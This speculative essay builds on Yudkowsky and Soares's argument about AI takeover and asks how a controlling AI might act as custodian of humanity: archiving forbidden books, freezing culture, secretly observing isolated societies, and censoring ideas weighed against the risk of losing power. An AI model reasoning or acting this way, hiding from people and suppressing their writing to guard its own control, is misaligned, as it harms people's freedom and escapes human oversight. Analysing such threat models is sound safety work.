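Yudkowsky and Soares think that an AI's interest in humans, as a piece of history or as something to study, would probably not keep anyone alive. In *Won't AI find us fascinating or historically important?*, a page of their book's online supplement, they argue that an AI interested in minds could build more interesting ones with the same matter and energy. An AI that wanted a record of humanity could preserve people's brains or store a description of their atoms in a file. The most plausible way they know for humans to continue is for an alien civilisation to buy a copy of this record and run digital people from it, which they do not consider a happy ending.

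If the AI did want living people as well, it would have good reason to keep an accurate archive, but it would not have to let people read it. The Qin court kept forbidden books in its archives while ordinary readers had to burn theirs. A custodian could do the same with every book ever written without losing anything it valued.

The AI might also try to keep people as they were when it took over, much as a living history museum keeps its actors to the tools and trades of one period. If it wanted to preserve the culture of the 2020s, it might let people read every old book, including Locke, Mencius and histories of the Haitian Revolution, but prevent anyone from writing a new one that changed people's minds.

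A custodian that wanted to study people would have a reason to leave their ideas alone, because it would want to see what they did next and meddling would spoil the observation. It might hide itself, since people behave differently when they know someone is watching. But to learn what political philosophy does to a society, it would have to compare societies that have it with others that don't. It might give one island a complete library and its neighbour a library without the history of revolts, then leave both alone for three hundred years, so that what people could read would depend on where they were born.

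### A custodian that is barely interested

An AI that kept people alive only because doing so took so few resources would not care whether their culture was genuine, but it would also have little reason to interfere. Its policy would depend almost entirely on whether it thought ideas were dangerous.

The more an AI cares about human culture, the larger the gain in safety it would need to justify censorship. Suppose an AI would give up at most one thousandth of everything it owns to keep human culture unedited. It should then ban a set of books only if the ban lowers its chance of losing everything by more than one in a thousand. For an AI that would give up only a trillionth, the threshold is one in a trillion. A ban that lowered the chance by one in a million would therefore be well worth imposing for the second AI, but not for the first.

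Both AIs would leave the books alone if monitoring had removed all danger from ideas. But no careful AI would be certain that it had, and the one barely interested in people would not mind if it was wrong to suspect that ideas were still dangerous.

A custodian that didn't value human writing might also censor carelessly. It might set a simple program to delete anything resembling a call to revolt and never check what else had gone, whereas one that valued the writing would read a suspicious book closely and perhaps remove a paragraph. The program would delete a good deal of Shakespeare, including the murder of Julius Caesar and Brutus's speech defending it.
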